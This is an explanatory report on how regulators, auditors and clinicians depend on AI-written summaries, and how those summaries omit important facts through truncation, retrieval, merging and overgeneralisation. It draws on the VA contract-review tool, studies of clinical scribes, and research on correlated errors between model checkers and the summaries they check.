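# How overseers rely on AI summaries, and what they miss

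## The steps between a set of documents and an overseer's decision

An AI summary is a short text that a large language model writes to stand in for longer documents. Overseers are people responsible for judging a system, an organisation or a case from its records. They include regulators, auditors, caseworkers, policy officials and the evaluators who test AI systems for safety. Overseers turn to summaries when they don't have time to read all the records.

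In a hypothetical case, a safety official at a regulator must decide whether a group of hospitals may keep using software that ranks incoming referrals by urgency. The supplier sends 3,000 pages of test reports, incident logs, change records and correspondence. Reading them at two minutes a page would take 100 hours, and the official has two days. The official instead reads a two-page summary written by a language model.

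How much this matters depends on what oversight is for. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which prevents failures before or while a system runs, from oversight, which detects them, usually afterwards or at the level of policy, and leads to remedies. They argue that an overseer must really understand the system and, most fundamentally, be able to detect its failures. An official who knows the referral software only through two pages can do this only to the extent that those pages describe the failures. AI safety work also relies heavily on documents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models.

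### From the file to the decision

Six steps lie between the records and the official's ruling.

| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Everything the supplier and the hospitals hold | The 3,000 pages that reach the regulator |
| Selecting | The 3,000 pages | The passages that software picks for the model, say 200 pages |
| Condensing | The 200 pages | The two-page digest |
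| Reading | The digest | The official's picture of the software |
| Checking | The digest, and whatever part of the file the official or a second model opens | A digest that the official accepts or corrects |
| Deciding | The official's picture, with any corrections | Approval, approval with conditions, or withdrawal |

The 3,000 pages are the source set, meaning all the records that the digest has to represent. If the supplier leaves a log out of the bundle, that log is outside the source set, and comparing the digest with the file will not reveal the omission. Records lost during selection are also easy to overlook. If the software passes over a change record dated 9 May, the model never receives it and the digest cannot include it. A checker can find this gap only by comparing the digest with the whole file, not just with the 200 selected pages.

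Unless the official already knows a lost fact, they can recover it only by checking the file. By then they have read the digest and formed a picture of the software, which affects which parts of the file seem worth opening.

### Omission, commission and coverage

Shrink the file to four sentences:

> In the March trial, the software ranked 12,000 referrals and matched the senior nurse's ranking in 94% of them. For children under five, the figure was 71%. The supplier switched off the under-fives module on 2 April. An update on 9 May switched it back on without a new test.

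And the digest to two:

> In a March trial of 12,000 referrals, the software matched the senior nurse's ranking in 94% of cases. In April, after complaints from parents, the supplier switched off the module for children under five.

A commission is content in a summary that the source set contradicts or does not support. The complaints from parents are a commission, since the file gives no reason for the switch-off. An omission is important content that is in the source set but missing from the summary. The digest omits the 71% figure and the update of 9 May. Coverage is the share of the important facts in the source set that the summary contains. If the important facts are the overall match, the poorer match for young children, the switch-off and the return of the module, the digest contains two of the four, so its coverage is 50%.

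If the complaints are removed, every remaining word of the digest is true, but coverage is still 50% and the reader still believes that the weak module is off. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) make the general point in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a summary can be fully supported by its source and still leave out a decision, qualification, quantity or condition on which the meaning depends.

Every summary leaves something out, so measuring its coverage requires deciding which facts are important. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that even a good clinical note can legitimately drop things that doctor and patient said. They also found that judgements of importance are unstable. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details from medical consultations, their agreement was 0.177 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is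 chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, two models from different families reached 0.662, although that comparison also used different graders and items. A coverage figure therefore means little without the list of facts used to calculate it. The law may supply part of that list for a regulator, but an evaluator of a new AI system will often have to write it from scratch.

A fact can also be partly present in a summary. In the consultation notes that Fox and colleagues used, 32% of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place, so a note could omit the main statement of a finding but still contain a trace of it under another heading. A two-page digest has less room for repetition, but traces occur there too. For example, if the digest had put the match at 94% "overall", that word might have led a wary reader to ask about the exceptions.

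### Why a gap is harder to check than a false statement

The official can check the phrase about complaints from parents by searching the file for "complaint" and reading the results. This doesn't work for the missing update, because the digest contains no claim about it to test and no term to search for. Karkehabadi and colleagues describe the difficulty as having no passage of output to inspect, and Fox and colleagues argue that a checker who asks "is anything missing?" has nothing specific to examine.

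To find what the digest leaves out, the official has to work out from the file what it should contain, and then look for each item. This is a much bigger job than checking what the digest says. A two-page digest might make thirty statements, each of which the official can look up, while a search for gaps starts from 3,000 pages. Officials use digests because they are short of time, and the lack of time affects the search for gaps most.

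Human reviewers, however, may catch omissions about as often as false statements. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught both kinds of planted error at roughly the same rate, and they suspect that the asymmetry they measured is specific to machine checkers. But the record of a single consultation is short, and a physician knows what it should contain, so the result may not carry over to an official with an unfamiliar file of thousands of pages.

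### Automation bias, complacency and "omission errors"

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and to discount, or not look for, evidence against it. Complacency is when a person stops monitoring an automated source closely because all seems well. Researchers typically treated the two separately until Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), combined them in one account. The review links complacency to multiple-task load, when other work competes with the automated task for a person's attention, as it does for an official with several open files.

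Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) criticize the term "complacency" in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* They point out that researchers disagree about what complacency is and how to measure it, and that using the term blames the operator when the tool may be at fault. They cite Wickens and Dixon's argument that operators may knowingly depend on an unreliable aid to save effort for other tasks. An official who has two days to do 100 hours of reading makes the same trade-off by relying on a summary, and may be right to do so.

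"Omission" has two meanings here. In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, an "omission error" is a person's failure to notice or act on a problem because an automated aid gave no alert. An omission in a summary is information missing from the text, whether or not anyone reads it. This second kind can cause the first. The digest lacks the 9 May update, so the official believes the under-fives module is off and sets no condition on its use. If the official had also had the change log to consult, they might well have set one.

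In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people in a simulated flight task missed events that an automated aid failed to announce. Of six such events, people with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while people working without one missed 0.18. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) predicts the same pattern in medicine: if an AI system omits a finding, automation bias will keep the clinician from catching it independently. This prediction is based on older research on other kinds of aid.

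Alberdi and colleagues describe more than one way a missing alert can lead to a missed response. The person may stop searching too early, or may see the sign but want stronger evidence before acting because the aid did not mark it. An official who comes across the May entry by chance could dismiss it as trivial for that reason. Skitka's participants had the gauges in front of them on the same screen, but the official has to open the file and find the page, so there is reason to expect the effect to be at least as strong with digests.

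### A working formula for unnoticed omissions

A rough estimate of what slips through needs three quantities. Let N be the number of important facts in the source set, c the coverage of the summary, and d the detection rate, meaning the share of omissions that the check finds. Then:

**expected unnoticed omissions = N × (1 − c) × (1 − d)**

The factor 1 − c is the share of important facts that the summary omits, and 1 − d is the share of those omissions that the check misses. In an invented example with N = 40, c = 0.85 and d = 0.5, the summary omits 40 × 0.15 = 6 facts, and the check misses 6 × 0.5 = 3 of them. Real omission rates differ widely between settings, but *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) reports that evaluations in medicine now find omission to be the most common failure of AI-drafted record summaries.

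Three is the average number of omissions the check misses. If it has an even chance of finding each of the six, independently of the others, the chance that it finds them all is just 1 in 64. To reduce the expected number missed to one, the official needs either a summary with 95% coverage or a check that finds five of every six omissions. The formula also gives every fact equal weight, though one of the three missed may be the untested module.

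### When the checker misses the same facts as the summariser

The formula is sound only if d is the share of this particular summariser's omissions that the check finds. Suppose the regulator took its 50% from a trial in which someone deleted facts at random from good summaries. A summariser's omissions are not random, and if it tends to drop facts that the checker also tends to overlook, the check will find fewer than half of the real omissions.

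Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out the mathematics for breast-cancer screening, where software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and a human reader examines the same image. If the two look separately, a sign of cancer escapes detection only when both miss it, and the probability of that is:

**P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(human misses) + covariance**

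The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the software are also hard for the reader. When the covariance is zero, the probability equals the plain product, which the working formula computes for each fact. A positive covariance makes the product too low.

The effect can be large. Divide the 40 facts into 30 prominent ones and 10 buried in appendices and footnotes, and compare two checkers.

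| | 30 prominent facts | 10 buried facts | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the summariser omits a fact | 5% | 45% | 15% |
| Expected omissions | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Chance that checker A misses a gap | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Expected unnoticed omissions with A | 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Chance that checker B misses a gap | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Expected unnoticed omissions with B | 1.05 | 1.35 | 2.4 |

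Checker A finds half the gaps when they fall at random, but only 30% of the gaps this summariser leaves, so the expected number unnoticed is 4.2 rather than 3. The extra 1.2 is the covariance, 0.03, multiplied by 40. Checker B finds only 40% of the gaps in the random trial, but it is the better choice because it is good at finding the gaps this summariser tends to leave. Strigini and colleagues hoped to identify real circumstances in which a designer should make the machine and user fail on different cases, even if that makes the machine somewhat less accurate.

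When the checker is a model judge, a second language model that assesses the summary against its source, the evidence suggests a positive covariance between the summarizer's omissions and the checker's misses. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models of different families and sizes largely agree on which information matters, so a second model may well overlook what the first one dropped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine model judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1%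 of the items. Adding a different type of automated judge may not solve the problem either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated across two types. These experiments scored answers, labels and grades, not gaps in summaries, so they suggest that the covariance is positive in document review but don't show how large it is.

The summary can itself lower a human checker's detection rate, because it changes how the person searches. Strigini and colleagues allow for this in a second model, which drops the assumption that person and machine work separately and uses the probability that the person fails given that the machine has failed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, found that readers with the software called patients back in 21%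 of decisions on cancers it had left unmarked, against 46% for a separate, non-randomised group without it. Similarly, a detection rate from officials who worked straight from the file could overstate what they would find after reading the digest. The value of d in the formula should therefore come from overseers who are reading this summariser's digests and looking for the gaps it actually leaves.

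## How a language model loses important content when it condenses documents

What a summary leaves out depends on how the software made it. A better model may omit fewer of the facts it receives, but it cannot summarize pages it never received.

### Text that never reaches the model

Every language model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a document exceeds the limit, a programmer's simplest option is to cut off the excess. A tool built for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, shortened documents this way in 2025.

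In February of that year, President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, started at the VA on 17 March and wrote the tool the next day. It was meant to identify contracts that the VA could cancel, which Lavingia labelled "MUNCHABLE". The VA had not disclosed AI's role in the process, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). That role became public in June, when the newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts.

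The tool made two passes over each contract. In the first, a model extracted details such as the contract number and total value, and wrote "Not found" for any it could not find. In the second, it judged whether the contract was "munchable". ProPublica found that in both passes the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. According to a code comment printed in the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, the text was cut "to stay within token limits". This puzzled experts because OpenAI's models accepted inputs more than 50 times as long. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

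The opening pages of these contracts held only sparse summary information. For one contract, every field came back "not found", and the model still labelled it munchable, assuming it covered administrative support. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients, which its text describes as critical safety devices. The fields could have come back empty because standard clauses filled the first pages or because the scan had no readable text. Either way, the "not found" entries clearly showed that the model had no information on which to base a label, but the tool had no rule to stop in such cases.

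It is harder to establish whether the tool's flags led the VA to cancel contracts. The tool flagged more than 2,000, and ProPublica found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. But Lavingia and the VA both told ProPublica that staff reviewed everything on the list before deciding. The VA had also announced 585 cancellations on 5 March, in *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025), nearly two weeks before the tool existed.

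ProPublica reported that two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate, citing the AI tool among their concerns. The resulting report, published in September 2026, found that the VA had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions examined (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). Contracting staff generally followed the rules for terminations (Heckman, 2026, *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*), but they had little time. On 21 February 2025, officials received 1,049 contract actions to review in under 11 hours (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million*). An internal email from before Lavingia's analysis limited staff to 255 characters when they argued for keeping a contract. Both episodes predate the tool, so they don't show how staff handled its list, but they show how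 little opportunity the VA's human review could give staff to recover lost detail.

A larger input limit lets a model take in more text, but long files can still exceed it. A limit fifty times the VA tool's would be about 125,000 words, while the 3,000-page file in the hospital case would be 1.2 million words at 400 words a page.

Text also goes missing when software converts files. A scanned page is a picture until character-recognition software turns it into text, and if the software fails, the model receives a blank. Attachments may sit in separate files that nobody uploads. When software flattens a table into text, a figure can lose its row and column headings, so that the 71% match for children under five becomes a number with no label. An overseer can catch some of these losses without judging what is important, by comparing the number of pages in the file with the number from which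 the software extracted text.

### Passages that no question fetches

When a file is too long to pass on whole, software can select from it. The usual method, called retrieval, splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, then passes on the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

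Suppose the software splits the hospital file into 6,000 half-page passages and gives the model the 400 highest-ranked, or 200 pages, to condense. The official asks, "How accurately does the software rank urgent referrals?" Passages about the March trial rank highly. The change record of 9 May reads "Build 4.2: PU5 re-enabled, regression suite skipped". It shares no words with the question, and unless the software can connect "PU5" with the under-fives module, the record may rank 3,000th and be left out even if the limit were doubled to 800 passages.

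A different question, such as "Which modules changed after the trial without a new test?", would probably have retrieved the record, but the official would need a reason to ask it. Retrieval therefore works well for known concerns but badly for unexpected problems. This is a serious limitation in oversight, where finding unexpected problems may be the reason for opening the file.

Asking an AI tool questions about a document has the same weakness, even when the tool can access every page. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that staff of the VA's inspector general use Copilot Chat, Microsoft's AI assistant, to review interview transcripts, questionnaire responses and other inspection data. An inspector who asks only specific questions about a transcript will mostly get answers to those questions.

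Passage size matters too, because a model can miss the connection between two facts that fall in different passages. *Large language models in climate and sustainability policy* (2025) warns that the context window, the stretch of text considered at one time, strongly affects which synergies and trade-offs between the UN's development goals an analysis finds. A policy official looking for conflicts between two goals could miss one if the software separates the paragraph that sets a target from the paragraph that describes its harm to the other goal.

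### Losses that multiply when summaries are merged

Software can avoid selecting passages by giving the model the whole file in pieces. It might divide the 3,000 pages into 60 bundles of 50. The model summarises each bundle, condenses those summaries in groups of ten, and merges the six results into the final digest. The model has now processed every page, but each fact has had to survive three rounds of condensing. If 90% of the important facts survive each round, coverage at the end is:

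**0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%**

If a model condenses documents in three rounds and each round keeps 90% of the important facts, then out of 40 such facts, 36 remain after the first round, about 32 after the second and about 29 after the third. To finish with 90% of the facts, each round would have to keep about 96.5%.

Multiplying the rates is exact when each rate is the share of the remaining facts that survives that round. It can mislead if someone measures the rate once, on a fresh set of documents, and uses it for all three rounds, because the facts that survive the first round tend to be the prominent ones. If 30 prominent facts each have a 97% chance of surviving a round and 10 buried facts each have a 69% chance, the first round keeps 90% overall, as before.

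| Expected facts remaining | 30 prominent facts | 10 buried facts | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 29.1 | 6.9 | 36.0 |
| After the second round | 28.2 | 4.8 | 33.0 |
| After the third round | 27.4 | 3.3 | 30.7 |

Final coverage is 77%, slightly higher than the simple product, but two-thirds of the buried facts have been lost. An official who has only the overall figure wouldn't know this.

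Merging can also lose a finding that no single bundle contains. One bundle's summary might mention that the supplier switched off the under-fives module in April, and another's might mention a routine software update in May. Each summary is reasonable for its own 50 pages, but the merging step no longer has the detail that connects them. If 12 hospitals each report the same fault once, the fault looks like an isolated event in every bundle. The model may drop it 12 times, although the 12 reports together would have been one of the most important facts in the file.

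### What the model treats as important

A model has to leave out most of a document to summarize it, and it can omit important content even when it has the full text.

One likely source of error is where content appears in a document. News articles and many reports put their main points first, so a model trained on such texts will probably favour openings. Oversight records are often ordered differently. For example, an incident log runs by date, and a test report may put its exceptions in an appendix.

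Repetition can similarly mislead a language model. Frequency is a sensible guide to importance in an essay, where recurring points are usually central, but in a supplier's file it partly reflects what the supplier chose to repeat. The 94% match might appear on a hundred pages and the 71% match for young children on one. Public consultations have the same problem when thousands of people send the same template letter and one engineer points out that the proposed rule cannot work. In *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Noveck (2026) argues that every act of compression determines what an institution sees and what disappears.

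Ranking content by frequency fails most badly for rare but serious events. Suppose the incident log holds 240 complaints about slow screens, 31 duplicate referrals and one case of a child whom the software ranked as routine and who was in intensive care two days later. A summary organised by frequency would lead with the slow screens and might omit the child's case. A safety official would want the reverse order, since one severe failure can matter more than hundreds of minor ones.

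A small test with newer models suggests the same. *The summary that ate the caveat* describes a March 2026 field test in which a researcher named Ross had ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Microsoft 365 Copilot summarise a historical source. The summaries left out nearly all of the narrative substance, along with the only woman who takes an active part in the events. That woman might have been a historian's reason to read the source, though a test on one text can't show how often summaries omit such content.

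The user's instructions also determine what the model treats as important, and they can be wrong. Lavingia told the VA model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but didn't explain how a hospital depends on everything else. The model flagged contracts for internet service as several layers removed from clinical care. It also flagged a compliance contract whose work it described as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing". More text would not have corrected these judgements. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies governments' use of AI, told ProPublica that deciding which work the VA could do itself takes a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and staffing, which the model lacked. ProPublica also found that the prompt's only clarifications in response to earlier errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts,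 and none addressed essential contracts flagged by mistake.

### Claims that survive without their qualifications

A summary can keep a finding but omit the conditions that limit it. This omission is especially easy to miss because a reader who looks for the finding will see it there. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Of these, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical journals, and the other 600 covered 100 full-length medical articles.

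The researchers looked for three ways in which a conclusion can become broader. It can drop a quantity and become a general statement about a whole category, move from the past tense to the present, or change from a description into a recommendation. For example, changing "In a March trial, the software matched the senior nurse's ranking in 94% of cases" to "The software matches senior nurses' rankings" broadens it in the first two ways. Changing it to "Hospitals should use the software" broadens it in the third.

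One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two specified weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the placebo.

The researchers tried three prompts. One simply asked for a summary, one told the model to work step by step, and one told it not to introduce inaccuracies. Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of the kinds the researchers counted. The summaries contained such conclusions much more often.

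| Model | Plain request | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Across all the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, but its drop from 31 summaries to 24 could be chance. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the request may have backfired, much as trying not to think of a pink elephant does in people, but they did not test this. Their prompt asked the models to avoid adding errors rather than to keep every limit on a finding. That may explain why the prompt didn't reduce broad conclusions, but it doesn't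 explain why they increased.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made a larger difference. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, where output varies least, than at 0.7. Many chat windows don't let users change this setting, so an official may be unable to use the simplest remedy in the study.

Human experts summarized the same material more accurately in this respect. Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of the full articles with summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion that the specialists' summaries had, and the specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. However, these were experts writing for experts, and a press officer or a hurried policy assistant might not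 do as well.

The measure counts some harmless changes as broadening, such as turning "was associated with" into "is associated with", a difference many readers would hardly notice. Peters and Chin-Yee also judged only whether the summary went further than its source, not whether the evidence supported the broader claim. The percentages therefore overstate the share of summaries that would mislead a decision-maker.

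The study's results also come from models that are now out of date. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions more than older models from the same companies, so there is no reason to assume that later releases have solved the problem. But Claude's summaries stayed fairly close to their sources, which suggests that the problem depends on how developers train a model and is not inherent in summarising. It probably occurs in compliance and safety work too, though perhaps at different rates, because audit findings and test results also hold only for a certain sample, period and set of conditions.

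### Four ways of reading the same 63 documents

Overseers might hope to avoid these losses by choosing the best method at the start. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Turobov and Coyle, 2026) compared four methods on 63 English-language United Nations documents about AI from 2017 to 2024. The task was thematic analysis, in which an analyst labels meaningful passages with short "codes" and groups the codes into themes.

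| Method | What it produced | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | Themes that included implicit relationships and unstated assumptions | Slow, and hard to apply to a large archive |
| A statistical topic model, which finds words that occur together | 14 rough topics | No quotations to support them |
| A customised version of GPT-4 in a chat window | 713 codes with quotations, from which the researchers built 12 themes | Some spurious output, instructions followed inconsistently, and length limits on very long documents |
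| A script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 codes with quotations, and 57 overlapping themes that became nine | The result depended on the rules for merging themes |

All four methods found the same core areas, including human rights, security and international cooperation. These subjects come up most often in UN documents on AI, so the agreement is reassuring about broad coverage but is little evidence about rare items. The experts still caught context that the models missed. A method that produces 713 codes does not necessarily cover more than one that produces 473, because it may have divided the same content more finely.

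Much can depend on how themes are merged. The script treated each document separately, so its raw output had 57 overlapping themes. Two further passes reduced them to nine, using criteria the researchers wrote and checking the surviving themes against the quotations. Turobov and Coyle regard whoever writes those criteria as the author of the themes. A different rule about when two themes are the same could have kept a minority concern separate or folded it into a larger heading.

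A short label can also lose a qualification even when the quotation beside it is exact. *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2024), an earlier paper on the same documents, includes "Regulation of Autonomous Weapons" in a sample of the chat model's codes. The attached quotation is from the UN Secretary-General, who called machines that can kill without human involvement "politically unacceptable" and wanted international law to prohibit them. An official who read only the list of codes would not learn that he wanted a ban. Reading the quotation easily corrects this, but if the model gave a passage no code, there is no quotation to check.

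Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among the four methods. Each method trades off speed, cost, depth and control, and the right balance depends on what the institution needs and who will answer for the result. An institution's data rules may also forbid both GPT-based methods, however accurate they are, because they sent documents to an outside company. Turobov and Coyle recommend that analysts use the assisted chat method by default, with people developing the themes, and that a named official approve the choice.

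Their conclusion is strongest for open-ended work, where nobody knows in advance which themes a good analysis should find. A regulator with a fixed list of facts to establish could use a technical test, running each method on files whose contents it already knows and comparing how many of the facts each one finds.

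## How often AI summaries leave out something important

Published omission rates for AI summaries range from about 3% to nearly 50%. Most come from medicine, where researchers can play a recorded consultation to an AI scribe (software that listens to a doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note) and compare the note with a transcript that takes minutes to read. Checking a summary of 3,000 pages this way would require someone to read all 3,000 pages, which may be why comparable figures for regulators' files are scarce.

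### Rates per sentence, per fact and per summary

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes written by three commercial scribes. It also cites two earlier counts, one in which Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors check a model's notes sentence by sentence, and one in which Taylor and colleagues had physicians assess 356 AI drafts of their own notes. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) scored five scribes against lists of key facts from 14 simulated appointments. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries of 100 emergency visits.

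| Study | Omission rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% | Sentences in the transcripts |
| Anderson and colleagues | 13% to 34%, depending on the product | Key facts in the appointments |
| Fox and colleagues | 15.4% | Notes with at least one omission |
| Taylor and colleagues | 18% | Notes with at least one omission |
| Williams and colleagues | 47% | Summaries with at least one omission |

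The lowest and highest of these figures could both be true of the same summaries. Suppose a source contains 18 important facts and a model drops each one with a probability of 3.45%, independently of the others. The share of summaries with at least one gap is then:

**1 − (1 − 0.0345)¹⁸ = 0.47, or 47%**

This doesn't reconcile the two studies, which used different material and different definitions of an omission. Errors also cluster, which leaves more summaries intact than the formula predicts. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the median note had no verified failure of any kind and the worst had 18. But the arithmetic explains most of the confusion about these numbers. If there were 40 important facts instead of 18, the same 3.45% omission rate would mean that three out of four digests left out at least one, even though a supplier could truthfully advertise a rate of 3%.

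Some of the spread in omission rates reflects real differences between products. The scribe that omitted 34% of the key facts was a free product whose notes averaged 271 words, against nearly 490 for the four paid ones. However, *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) found no significant link between the length of a summary and its number of errors across seven commercial products.

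Users' complaints are a rougher measure. For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries of patients' records. Missing information drew 46 comments, and false information drew five. One physician pointed out that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, which was mentioned in one of the summarised notes. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits, chiefly the tool's cap of 8,192 tokens for input and output combined, which in one case restricted the summary to two notes. The tool ran the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and current models accept far more text.

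The 46 comments don't give a rate, because one summary could receive several comments and the physicians could report only the gaps they noticed. Their quick ratings were even less informative, because some summaries they marked as positive were criticized in the free-text box.

### Omissions as a share of all errors

The most quoted figure is that omissions make up 54% to 86% of the errors in AI-written clinical notes. It comes from audits in which human reviewers listed every error they found in a set of notes. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had medical residents read scripts of real appointments aloud to two commercial AI scribes and then look for errors in the drafts. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, gave ChatGPT-4 transcripts of 14 simulated appointments,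 three times each.

| Audit | What it tested | Omissions as a share of all errors | Number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Two scribes, 44 notes | 83% and 54% | 3.0 and 2.8 per note |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes, 14 appointments | 76.3% | 16.4 per case |
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, 14 appointments | 86.3% | 23.6 per case |
| Draper and colleagues | Seven scribes, eight consultations | 83.8% | Median of 1 to 6 omissions per consultation, depending on the product |

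The percentage of errors that are omissions is a poor measure of how much is missing. If an AI scribe omits five facts and invents five, omissions are 50% of its errors. If the developer then stops all the inventions, that figure rises to 100%, even though the notes are better and still omit five facts.

The number of errors reviewers find depends heavily on how they look for them. Biro's residents found about three per note by reading the drafts. Anderson's and Kernberg's teams checked each note against a prepared list of key facts and found 16 and 24 per case. The products also differed, but a reviewer with a list will catch gaps that a reviewer without one would miss.

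Most omissions are minor. In the study by Draper and colleagues, four doctors rated the severity of every error, and only 5.3% of omissions scored 4 or more out of 5, the range for errors that could delay a diagnosis, affect treatment or prove fatal. By comparison, 18.8% of invented statements and 17.6% of factual inaccuracies scored that high. But omissions were so common that they still accounted for most of the severe errors. Of every 1,000 errors, about 838 were omissions, of which 44 were severe, while inventions and inaccuracies together contributed about 30 severe errors. An overseer who dismissed omissions as trivial would therefore miss about 60% of the severe errors.

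Repeated runs don't lose the same facts. Kernberg and colleagues found that only 53% of the key facts came out correctly in all three notes from the same transcript, so a regulator can't assume that the next summary will be as accurate as the one they checked. More worryingly, some facts were hard for every product. Anderson and colleagues report that all five scribes missed or garbled the same 4.3% of the key facts. If their errors were independent, multiplying their average error rates would give about 0.1%.

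### One set of notes, two instructions

Fox and colleagues studied how much of a failure rate comes from the reviewer. Their three scribes wrote notes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded with actors and some invented for the study. A language model made 12 passes over every note, proposed 13,678 possible errors, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled their disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 of the 565 notes, for a headline rate of 31.3%, which covers failures of every kind. A physician who took part in the study upheld 20 of 21 findings in a blind check, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12.

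One AI scribe repeatedly left out the doctor's working diagnosis. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note recorded only the advice that followed. The diagnosis was missing with both of the product's note templates but not in the other two products, which suggests a flaw in the note's format. Such a flaw is serious for an overseer because it can remove the same kind of fact from every document, but it is easy to find once someone knows to look.

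Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings, compared with 54% to 86% in the human audits. The reviewing models upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can confirm a fabrication by checking whether the statement appears in the transcript, but confirming an omission requires judging that the note should have included the fact. A model told to refute suspected errors can nearly always argue that the note didn't need to include it.

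The team tested those orders on 115 of the notes, changing only the instruction given to the reviewer. Under the strict instruction, the reviewer had to reject a suspected error if rejecting it was at all defensible. Under the lenient one, the reviewer had to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the patient's record.

| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors upheld, of 1,295 | Notes with at least one |
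|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Other company's model, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Stricter model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes can therefore be counted as mostly clean or almost all defective. Neither figure is the true rate, and no outside standard could settle the matter. Some evidence suggests that clinicians lean towards the more lenient standard for accepting a candidate as a failure. Two clinicians reviewed, between them, 13 important candidates that the models had rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine failures. But the sample is tiny, and both clinicians accepted nearly every candidate they saw.

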